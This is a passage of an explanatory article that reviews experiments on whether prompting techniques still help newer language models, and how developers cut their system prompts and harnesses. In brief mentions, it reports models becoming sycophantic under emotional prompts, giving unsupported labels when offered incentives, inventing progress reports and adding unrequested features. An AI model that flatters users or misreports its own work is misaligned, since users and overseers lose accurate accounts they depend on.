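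| Model | Plain | Two examples | Step by step | Steps with good and wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 |

The gain from two examples shrank from about 10% for GPT-3.5 to 3% for GPT-4o. For Qwen, a loss of about 5.5% became a gain of 2.4%, and for Mistral the effect hardly changed. These results don't show a general decline. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that each family of models changes differently from one version to the next, which fits the table, although some of the differences are very small. Qwen2.5's gain is fewer than two tasks, and in one of the three runs the examples made it slightly worse.

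Even the decline from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is uncertain, because the earlier study that Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated found a larger gain from examples for GPT-4o. On the same 195 tasks, examples raised its score from 47.7% to 51.6%. That is a relative gain of about 8%, close to what GPT-3.5 gained in the new experiment.

The step-by-step instruction did not help GPT-3.5 either, so the fact that it didn't help GPT-4o can't be evidence that the advice has gone out of date. The prompt's wording may partly explain the lack of benefit. It asked for a Python function in one code block and also for a step-by-step explanation, and a model that writes the code first can't improve it by explaining it afterwards.

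### Repeating the prompt

One newer tip is to send the whole prompt twice. This may plausibly help because a language model reads from left to right, so it can't take the end of a prompt into account when it processes the start. If a list of options comes before the question, the model processes the options without any information about the question. In a second copy, every word comes after the full text of the first.

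Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the prompt at Google on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they told the models not to reason, repetition did significantly better in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse in none. Their significance threshold was loose, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results in 70 tests, split between gains and losses. Padding the prompts to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit wasn't due to length.

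The blog post *Prompt engineering is far from dead* spread a different number: repetition "improves accuracy from 21% to 97%" on non-reasoning models. That result is for one small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on one task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, which the researchers had designed to show the technique at its best. Gains on standard tests were smaller, especially when the question came before the options.

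ReasonLab also tested repetition and found no benefit. Among models without reasoning, repetition lowered average accuracy by 1.15 points. ReasonLab calls this drop insignificant in its text but reports a p-value of 0.017 in its table, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 17 times in 1,000. Because the study compared seven techniques with the direct prompt, one such p-value is weak evidence of harm.

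The two studies have no models in common. Leviathan and colleagues used models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, while the models without reasoning in ReasonLab came from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families. Both studies used questions from OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro, so the choice of test probably doesn't fully explain their different results. An earlier paper, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), also found no effect, but it repeated only the question, not the accompanying passage. The results suggest that repetition helped some models of early 2025 and should not be expected to help others.

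Both studies found that repeating the prompt helps little when the model reasons. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step thinking, repetition won 5 tests, lost 1 and tied 22. They point out that models often begin reasoning by restating the question, which already repeats it. Like "think step by step", this tip appears to be becoming unnecessary because models do it without being told.

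### How to read a small reversal

In some experiments, a technique that helped an older model hurt a newer one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, calls this a "prompting inversion". Khan wrote a strict prompt for GSM8K that told the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers given and ignore common sense. GPT-4o solved 97% of 100 problems with the strict prompt and 93% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 solved 94.00% of 1,317 problems with the strict prompt and 96.36% with the ordinary one.

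Both differences look small, but they are not equally good evidence. The standard error of the difference between two percentages, p₁ and p₂, each from n problems, is roughly

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Problems | Strict prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
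| GPT-4o | 100 | 97.00% | 93.00% | +4.00 points | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | −2.36 points | 0.8 points |

GPT-4o's four-point gain is only 1.3 standard errors, so the strict prompt may not have helped. GPT-5's smaller loss is 2.8 standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. An inversion requires both a real gain and a real loss, and only the loss has reasonable support.

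This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both prompts used the same problems. A better test uses only the problems that GPT-4o got right with one prompt and wrong with the other. Khan reports four that it got right only with the strict prompt, and the totals imply that there were none it got right only with the other. But if the prompts were equally good, all four would still favor the same prompt one time in eight.

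One of the four problems on which Khan's whole case rests is also faulty. The task is to find the next number after 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, and the stated rule is that each term is the previous term plus its own position. The numbers don't follow that rule. They go up by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next should be 17, which is what GPT-4o answered with the ordinary prompt. Khan marked this wrong because the stated rule gives 18.

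The GPT-5 result is statistically stronger, but it doesn't support the paper's title. GPT-5 solved 1,238 of 1,317 problems with the strict prompt and the same number with a plain question, so the strict rules did no harm compared with no prompt engineering. It did best with the old step-by-step phrase, solving 31 more problems. Some of that gain may again be due to scoring, because that prompt included an instruction to state the final answer clearly. The plain question didn't, which could have made plain answers harder for the software to read.

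It is unclear which model Khan tested. The paper lists it as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and ReasonLab lists its version as 2025-08-07. The name may be a simple mistake, but another researcher could not use it to repeat the experiment. Khan also ran each problem only once per prompt, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between runs.

### Size, ceilings and old models

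Newer models, such as Mistral-Large, are often bigger too, so it is hard to tell which difference made a technique unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues found that examples improved the reasoning of Qwen-7B, from 2023, but not that of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a 2024 model less than a quarter of its size. Size can't explain this result, so the explanation is probably the newer model's training. The newer model may have learned to reason better in general, or its training data may have included more problems like the ones in the test.

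A second difficulty is that a model with a high score has little room to improve. o1-mini solved 93.9% of HumanEval with a plain request, so no prompt could have raised its score by more than about six points. One way to allow for this is to compare the share of errors that a technique removes. In the results from Pushkin and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" removed 43% of Llama's errors, 20% of Qwen's and 14% of Mathstral's. The decline is less steep than in the raw scores, but it remains. Limited room to improve can't explain the ReasonLab result, because the reasoning models there got 29% of the questions wrong and the phrase still didn't help them.

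The models in these experiments are also old by the standards of late 2026. The newest reasoning model on which any of these researchers tried the phrase was GPT-5, if Khan's label is right about that much. Later reasoning models seem unlikely to need the phrase again, since their developers have continued to train them to reason. The case for examples is harder to extrapolate. Shihipar complained that examples in Claude Code held back the model's own ideas, which none of these experiments measured, and nearly all of the tests have one right answer or a fixed set of labels.

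## Experiments on personas, politeness, tips and threats

People also add phrases to prompts that give the model no information about the problem, such as telling it that it is an expert, that the answer matters to their career, or that they will tip it for a good answer or punish it for a bad one. In recent experiments, these phrases have mostly had little effect on accuracy. Either they stopped working on newer models, or they never worked and early users mistook luck for an effect. A phrase that once worked should still reliably improve accuracy on older models.

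### How a useless phrase can seem to work

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. A user asks it, gets a wrong answer, and tries again with "This is very important to my career" at the end. If the phrase has no effect, the second answer will be right 60% of the time, so 24% of users who follow this routine (0.4 × 0.6) will get a wrong answer and then a right one, and the phrase will seem to have helped. Almost nobody tests whether adding the phrase after a right answer leads to a wrong one, because a user who gets a right answer has no reason to ask again. People are probably also more likely to remember and share a phrase that seemed to work.

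A phrase can have a large effect on one question without being useful in general. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times, beginning the prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The success rates differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole test these differences cancelled out, and neither opening was significantly better.

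Trying many phrases makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose that someone tests 20 useless phrases on the same 100 questions. Each phrase changes the result on about 10% of the questions, and is as likely to turn a right answer wrong as a wrong answer right. A single phrase then has a 7.6% chance of gaining at least 5 points, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.076)²⁰ ≈ 0.79.

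The tester will therefore find a "winning" phrase about four times in five. If each phrase changes only 5% of the results, the chance is still 36%. The 5% figure is realistic, since *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) found that adding a single space to a prompt changed over 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, even phrases that change 10% of the results would produce a false winner in fewer than one in 100,000 such searches.

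### Sixty encouraging prompts

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, ran a search of this kind at the software company VMware. They combined five openings, such as "You are an expert mathematician", with three task descriptions and four endings, such as "This will be fun!" Each group included a blank option. They tried all 60 combinations as system prompts on three open models, using 100 problems from GSM8K. The table gives the results with chain-of-thought prompting.

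| Model | No system prompt | Average of all 60 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 40.3% | 35% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47% | 45.4% | 41% | 49% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63% | 66.2% | 62% | 70% |

On Mistral-7B, every combination of encouraging phrases did at least as well as an empty system prompt. This is weaker evidence for encouragement than it looks, because all the comparisons share one baseline. If the empty prompt scored low by chance, every combination would look good. On Llama 2 13B, the average combination did slightly worse than the empty prompt. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend".

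They also had each model write and select its own prompts, with strange results. One of Llama 2 70B's best prompts began, "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence". In *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead*, Battle told IEEE Spectrum that no human should ever tune prompts by hand again. The evidence for this is mixed. Llama 2 70B's best hand-written prompt scored 70% on the original problems but 39% on another 100. Its automatic prompt scored 60% and 61% on the same two sets. The automatic prompt was steadier and averaged higher, but each prompt beat the other on the problems the researchers had used to choose it.

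### Expert personas

A *persona* is a role that the prompt gives the model, as in "You are an expert in tax law". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It used open instruction-tuned models from four families, later including some from 2024. No role significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without one, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than other roles.

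Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy considerably. But with 162 roles tried on each question, one will often produce the right answer by luck. The methods tested for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

Personas can lower accuracy too. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models and found that the average MMLU score fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. They speculate that a persona makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

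However, role descriptions did help the models without built-in reasoning that Preet and colleagues tested, though perhaps only by getting them to write more before answering. Hu and colleagues' results for reasoning models fit this explanation, because almost any persona raised the models' overall scores on open-ended tasks, and an expert in the right subject had no clear advantage over a random one.

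Personas are more useful for style and format. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of 10, long personas improved scores for writing, role-play and extracting information from text, but lowered them for coding. Each category has only ten questions, so the exact changes are uncertain. In one example, a model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. With a writing persona, it added a subject line and listed three specific points for comment, and its grade rose from 7 to 9.

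### Emotional appeals and "Take a deep breath"

The best-known claim about emotional appeals comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. Their method, EmotionPrompt, added 11 sentences, including the one about the user's career, to prompts for six models. They reported relative gains of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones.

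Both figures depend on choosing the best sentence after seeing the results. On the simple tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt, the models averaged 51.65% with the original prompts and 51.98% with an average emotional sentence. The score reached 55.24% only when the researchers picked the best sentence for each task. With an average sentence, GPT-4's score fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. Most of the 115% comes from a group of machine-written prompts that originally scored only 2.39, on a scale where human experts score 100.

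Some of the effect may still have been real. When the prompt also contained five solved examples, the sentences on average raised the scores of all six models, by about two points overall. In a separate study, 106 people rated GPT-4's open-ended answers about 11% higher when the prompt included an emotional sentence. Accuracy tests can't rule out that kind of improvement.

Later results are mostly less encouraging. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings usually change accuracy only a little, and the effect varies with the task, the model and the emotion. By contrast, Patel and Liang (2026) found in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that positive emotional prompts made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic, meaning that the model was more likely to flatter or agree with the user.

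"Take a deep breath" has a stronger basis, because it came from a systematic search. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed a language model a list of earlier instructions with their scores on training problems and asked it to write better ones. They scored the new instructions, added them to the list and repeated the process. For Google's PaLM 2-L, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction.

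These gains are much too large to be luck, but the mention of breathing probably contributed little to them. Another search produced "Break this down", which scored 79.9%. Both phrases get PaLM 2-L, a base model, to write out its working, so "Take a deep breath" lost its value for the same reason "think step by step" did.

### Tips

In late 2023 a post on X suggested that a chatbot gives better answers to someone who offers it a tip. Within weeks, Salinas and Morstatter tested this on 11 classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, by adding a promise like "I'm going to tip $10 for a perfect response!" to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

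| Added to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

With 11,000 answers per prompt, Llama 2 7B's gain of more than ten points can't be chance. But the model also gained 7.6 points when the researchers rephrased the question as a command, so it was sensitive to wording in general. Tips made Llama 2 70B worse and hardly affected ChatGPT, so for tasks with fixed answers like these, the original advice was wrong for the chatbot most people were using at the time. The test can't show whether a tip made ChatGPT's open-ended replies longer or more detailed.

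### Politeness, rudeness and threats

Researchers disagree about whether rude prompts help or hurt. In *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness and tested them on 5,700 MMLU questions.

| Model | Politest prompt | Second-rudest | Rudest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 55.11% | 51.28% | 28.44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.02% | 57.14% | 51.93% |
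| GPT-4 | 75.82% | 76.56% | 76.47% |

Most of the harm came from the rudest prompt, which called the model a scumbag. With that prompt, Llama 2 scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have refused to answer many of the questions. The insult did not lower GPT-4's score.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported the opposite result for GPT-4o, which answered 84.8% of questions correctly after very rude openings and 80.8% after very polite ones. With only 50 questions, that is a difference of two questions. The significance test compared ten runs on the same 50, so it can show that GPT-4o would probably repeat the pattern on those questions, but not that rudeness would help on others.

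The pattern didn't last even on those 50 questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran them for a second paper called *Mind Your Tone* and got 82.6% with very rude openings and 82.2% with very polite ones. On 570 MMLU questions, the scores were 81.2% and 81.0%.

A larger study suggests that rude prompts do slightly worse. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on about 1,450 questions in six subjects. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, and better in only 5. Only four of all 54 comparisons, which included polite against neutral, were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Pooling the subjects gave differences of less than two points.

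Threats have given equally unstable results. Dobariya and Kumar's 570-question test included openings such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) used the same questions in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, with a new threat, a new neutral opening and an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows how accuracy changed when a threat replaced the neutral opening.

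| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.0 points | +0.9 points |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 points | −1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 points | −1.2 points |

The effect changed direction between the two experiments for three of the four models. GPT-5-nano's drop in accuracy in the first experiment was too large to be chance, so some threats can lower accuracy in some conditions. But the results of one experiment would not have predicted the results of the other, and neither experiment supports threatening a model to make it more accurate.

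In the second experiment, the opening also affected the length of the answers much more than their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote about 80% more after a polite opening than after a neutral one. Tone may not be the cause, because the neutral opening included a request for "the single letter" of the correct option.

### What expired and what remains useful

"Take a deep breath" is the clearest case of a phrase that worked and then stopped working. Severe insults also made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B perform worse, and tips helped Llama 2 7B. But tips already had no effect on ChatGPT, and insults had none on GPT-4, so it was always wrong to apply these findings to chatbots in general. There was never good evidence that expert personas or rudeness make instruction-tuned models more accurate. Emotional appeals are harder to judge, because the original study found a small average gain in some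 conditions but exaggerated it by selecting the best phrases.

A persona is still a convenient way to ask for a certain tone, format or level of detail. Incentives can still change what a model does if they indicate which kind of answer the user wants, and this can backfire. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to label people's occupations from texts, some of which gave no evidence of the occupation. The correct label for those texts was "cannot determine", but the model sometimes gave the occupation of a famous person with the same name. It gave unsupported labels 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for invented ones. Offering money for a definite answer raised the gap to 29.3 points, and threatening to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7. Reminding the model that different people can share a name reduced the gap to zero.

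## Prompts and official guides that developers rewrote

When a company deletes an instruction from its own product, it is relying on the model to work well without it, and users will notice if it doesn't. Deletions are therefore better evidence of what developers believe than advice alone, though they don't prove the belief correct. The best-documented case is Claude Code.

### What Anthropic cut from Claude Code

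In his post of 24 July 2026 for Anthropic, Shihipar reported that the team had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. He had told Willison earlier that month that the cut also applied to Claude Opus 4.8. The post pairs old practices with new ones, and four of the pairs concern the text of the prompt.

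One change was to replace strict rules with instructions that rely on the model's judgement. When Claude Code was new, the team wanted above all to prevent disasters such as deleted files, so it wrote strong rules that it knew would sometimes be wrong. The old prompt told Claude to "default to writing no comments" in code and to keep any comment to one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the team accepted that this rule would be wrong for users who wanted documentation and for complex code that needed a longer explanation. The new prompt tells Claude to write code like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

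Wu gave Willison another example. The prompt used to include an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface, which wastes time if the user only wants a quick change to a few words. The team reworded this to ask Claude to run the app after larger changes. Wu thought even the new version was probably flawed, because "large" is vague and small changes may need testing too.

The team also stopped relying on examples. Its first rule for tools had been to show Claude how to use them, but examples now hold the model back, so the team tries to make each tool's options clear without them. For instance, the to-do list tool accepts only the statuses "pending", "in_progress" and "completed", which suggest how to use it.

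The system prompt used to include detailed instructions for code review because, although most requests didn't need them, they were crucial for those that did. Claude has since become good at finding information when it needs it, so the team moved them into *skills*, files of instructions that Claude opens when they are relevant. The old prompt also explained some tools twice, in the main text and in the tools' own descriptions, because earlier models sometimes needed an instruction repeated or were more likely to follow one near the end of their input than one near the start. The team now explains these tools only in the descriptions.

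The 80% figure overstates how much Anthropic stopped telling Claude, because it moved some of the text to places where Claude can still read it. Anthropic hasn't published how much it deleted outright.

"No measurable loss" also depends on what the team measured. Wu told Willison that the team's tests mainly check whether Claude can fix a bug and pass all the tests when given a complete task description and the full codebase. The team was still building tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. An incorrect comment doesn't make a program fail its tests, so a good coding score after the change is weak evidence that newer models write good comments, the subject of the old rule.

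The overall score could also stay the same if deleting one rule helped and deleting another hurt. The result supports the claim that newer models do about as well on these tests without the old text as a whole, but it doesn't show which old rules had become unnecessary.

The team kept the full prompt for older models, even though a single prompt for every model would be easier to maintain, so it evidently believes that those models still need the rules.

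### The smaller changes of September 2025

Claude Code's system prompt changed much less when Anthropic released version 2.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't publish this prompt, but parts of it are visible while the program runs. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* reports that the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, about 10%.

Many of the edits softened commands. For example, Anthropic replaced an order to answer in fewer than four lines with a statement that concise responses are generally shorter than four lines. Anthropic also removed a line that forbade comments in capital letters unless the user asked for them.

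Anthropic may have brought back the ban on comments. The rule that Shihipar quoted in 2026 is worded differently from the one Anthropic removed in 2025, so the team may have added a milder version later, or he may have been quoting a different early version. If the team did bring the rule back, it had dropped it too soon.

The instructions for Git, the program that records versions of code, became stricter, growing from one rule to seven, including bans on destructive commands and on overwriting a project's main version by force. The comparison's author thinks these rules responded to real incidents, which is plausible but only a guess. A more capable model can still need strict rules for actions that are hard to undo, especially if users let it do more on its own.

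### When the official advice changed

AI companies also publish prompting guides for outside developers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give exact dates for many changes. For OpenAI and Google, it is often possible to show only that a piece of advice was in place by a certain date.

| Date | Product or model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's developer console | Default temperature for new prompts rises from 0 to 1 |
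| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers can no longer start the model's reply for it |
| By 25 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Anthropic advises against forceful wording in capitals |
| By 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Any temperature other than the default causes an error |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Some requests to write out reasoning lead to a refusal |
| By 21 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI advises removing repeated instructions and examples |
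| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | The model ignores the temperature setting |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI tells developers to leave out temperature |

**Step-by-step instructions.** OpenAI had already told users of o1 and its successors that they didn't need to ask for step-by-step thinking. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* extended this advice to detailed plans written by the developer. According to the guide, old prompts often specify too much of the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track. That extra detail can now narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical, so the guide recommends describing the result instead. For a customer complaint, the prompt might say that the model must decide eligibility from the policy and account data and complete any permitted action before replying.

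Google has moved in the same direction. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with general instructions and a simple prompt. Since Gemini 3, developers have been able to limit the depth of reasoning with a setting announced in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025). For faster answers, Google Cloud suggests a low setting and an instruction such as "think silently", which is nearly the opposite of the old phrase.

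Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* keeps chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback for when the model's built-in reasoning is off. But on several newer models, including Fable 5, asking the model to write out its reasoning may lead to a refusal. Anthropic links these refusals to its terms of service, which restrict reverse engineering and copying of its models. An old prompt can therefore fail on a new model because of company policy, even if the technique itself would do no harm.

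Developers used to write instructions like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because earlier Claude models didn't use their tools often enough. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same wording can make them overuse tools. Anthropic now recommends plain wording, such as "Use this tool when...". *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) records the advice on 25 March. The passage names Opus 4.6, so this version was probably written in the seven weeks between that model's release and 25 March.

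OpenAI similarly advises developers using GPT-5.5 to reserve words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. Anthropic is less consistent. Its guide advising against aggressive language also includes a sample prompt that contains the instruction "you MUST read the file before answering".

Encouraging a model to try harder has become riskier too. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic suggested adding "Don't hold back. Give it your all." to requests for web page designs. It now warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add files and features that nobody requested, and offers a prompt to discourage this. This isn't a direct reversal, because the 2025 advice was about visual design and the newer warning is about code.

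**Low temperature.** A model gives each possible next token a score, z, and the temperature, T, determines how strongly it favours the highest-scoring tokens. The probability of choosing token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If one of two candidates scores 1 point higher than the other, the model chooses it about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.2. This is why Gwern recommended a low temperature for questions with one right answer.

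Google Cloud strongly recommended leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0, warning that lower values could make the model loop or perform worse, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* reports that these later models disregard the setting, so a developer can keep sending a low temperature without noticing that it has no effect. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers had to remove temperature from a GPT-6 request only when reasoning was on. In GPT-6.2, reasoning is always on and they always have to leave the setting out.

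These changes are weak evidence that a low temperature makes answers worse. Anthropic raised its console's default in 2025 only to match the default elsewhere in its service. A company can have other reasons to lock the setting. For example, Anthropic notes that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack its hidden watermark if the developer has changed the temperature, though it doesn't say that this is why newer models reject other values. Google did give a performance reason, but no figures.

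*Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer, which the model continues. It is a chat-model version of the old GPT-3 trick of writing the beginning of a document. A developer who wanted JSON, a data format that programs can read, would start the answer with an opening brace so that the model had to go straight into the data. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was current, said that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve Claude's performance".

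Since Opus 4.6, a request that ends with a prefilled reply returns an error. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are no longer necessary. But structured outputs, a software feature that makes answers follow a specified format, also replaced part of the technique. It left beta on Anthropic's main service a week before Opus 4.6 came out. Developers had also used prefilling to get around unnecessary refusals, so removing it may have had a safety benefit, although Anthropic doesn't mention one.

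At least a developer who still relies on prefilling finds out at once, unlike one who still writes "think step by step".

### Advice that grew or changed back

Newer guides also add instructions, because new models have new faults. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, so OpenAI offered several paragraphs telling it to "bias towards action". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* still recommends such prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. But it also recommends telling Fable 5 to check every progress report against actual results, which nearly eliminated invented reports in Anthropic's tests.

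Some advice has reversed more than once. OpenAI warned that telling GPT-5.6 to "be concise" could make its answers too short, because it already wrote more concisely than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra then tended towards detailed answers, so OpenAI recommended specifying a style. GPT-6.2 Astra is concise again, and OpenAI again tells developers to reconsider the instruction. All of these models could write briefly. The instruction only corrected their default length, which can increase or decrease with each release.

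Models of the same generation can need different advice too. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to check its work before finishing, except with Opus 5, which does so without being asked and may check too much if told to. For long tasks on Fable 5, Anthropic recommends explicit instructions to verify.

Anthropic's advice on examples appears contradictory. Shihipar wrote that examples limit the newest models, while the company's general guide, which covers the same models, calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. Both can be right, since Shihipar was writing about how Claude uses tools. In the few-shot experiments, strong models mostly needed examples to show the format. OpenAI recommends keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured fault.

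### Other teams that shortened their prompts

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports a stronger result than Anthropic did. In a sample of internal coding-agent tests, setups with shorter system prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher and used 41–66% fewer tokens. The higher scores suggest that some of the old text was harmful, not just unnecessary. But OpenAI doesn't describe the tests or the deleted text, and it calls the figures directional. It advises developers to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerun the same tests. This method, called ablation, is a much better way to find out which instructions matter than cutting most of a prompt at once.

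After reading Shihipar's post, the hosting company Upsun removed about 80% of the system prompt from a code-review program it sells and replaced four specialised reviewers with one. *Prompts are the new legacy code*, Upsun's own account, reports no change in quality in tests run mainly on Claude Opus 5. The cost of a full test run fell from about $20 to about $7, and reviews came back about 25% faster.

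Keeping the model fixed makes this a fairer comparison than changing the model along with the prompt. It suggests that Opus 5 didn't need the old instructions, but not that earlier models needed them. It also can't show how much of the saving came from the shorter prompt, because the four reviewers had each been reading the same code.

The quality result is less certain. Upsun had only 25 test cases, all written by hand. Suppose that the shorter prompt ruins one review in 20 that the old prompt would have got right. The chance that none of 25 cases reveals this is

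0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%.

Upsun also removed five cases that the shorter prompt had failed, explaining that the old prompt had passed them only because it contained a phrase that happened to match them. That is a good reason to distrust those cases, but the team decided to remove them after seeing that they favoured the old prompt. New cases written after the change would have been a fairer test.

Upsun's clearest evidence of harm comes from another product, which looks for performance problems in customers' software. The product once found a problem but discarded it because of a narrow rule written for an unrelated case. Upsun also found that a model asked to make a prompt shorter and more general usually added another special case instead.

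### How much to trust the companies

AI companies are well placed to notice when a prompt goes out of date, because they can test a model before its release, and Anthropic's employees use Claude Code every day. But the companies also want customers to move to their newest models, and the news that a model needs less instruction is good publicity. They also choose the tests, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the scores behind its claim about shorter prompts.

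Outsiders have few ways to check these rewrites. Willison (2026) wrote on 2 September that Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its Claude chat apps, but not those of Claude Code. Developers also remove old guides. Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved a copy of Google's Gemini 3 guide on 26 June, about seven months after Gemini 3 became available to developers, and the page already carried a notice that Google would remove it.

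Advice that looks independent may also come from the model's developer. In *Most of What You Know About Prompting Is From 2023*, Bryson (2026) warns that capital letters and seven-step plans now backfire, and reports having used both. But Bryson checked the claims in the series against Anthropic's documentation, and acknowledges that this is a weakness because the company is describing its own product. Posts like this show that the new advice is spreading, but add little evidence that it is right. Bryson recommends keeping a small set of test prompts and rerunning them with every new model.

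## Agent software built around weaknesses that disappeared

A developer can delete an outdated instruction from a prompt in seconds, but software written around an outdated belief is harder to remove because other code comes to depend on it. For agents, that software is the harness.

The harness runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the conversation, until the model replies that it has finished. The model can take in a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*, and a long task can fill it.

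An agent harness needn't do much. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has a single tool and about 100 lines of Python, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.12 million lines of code. Much of the difference is in safety checks, the user interface and links to other software, which people need however good the model is. But developers also add parts because they believe the model can't do something alone. For instance, they split a job into pieces because they expect the model to lose track of the whole.

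In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic wrote that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own", and that such assumptions can quickly go stale. The claim doesn't hold for safety checks, but it fits the harness in the article, which Anthropic changed with each new Claude model.

### Context resets

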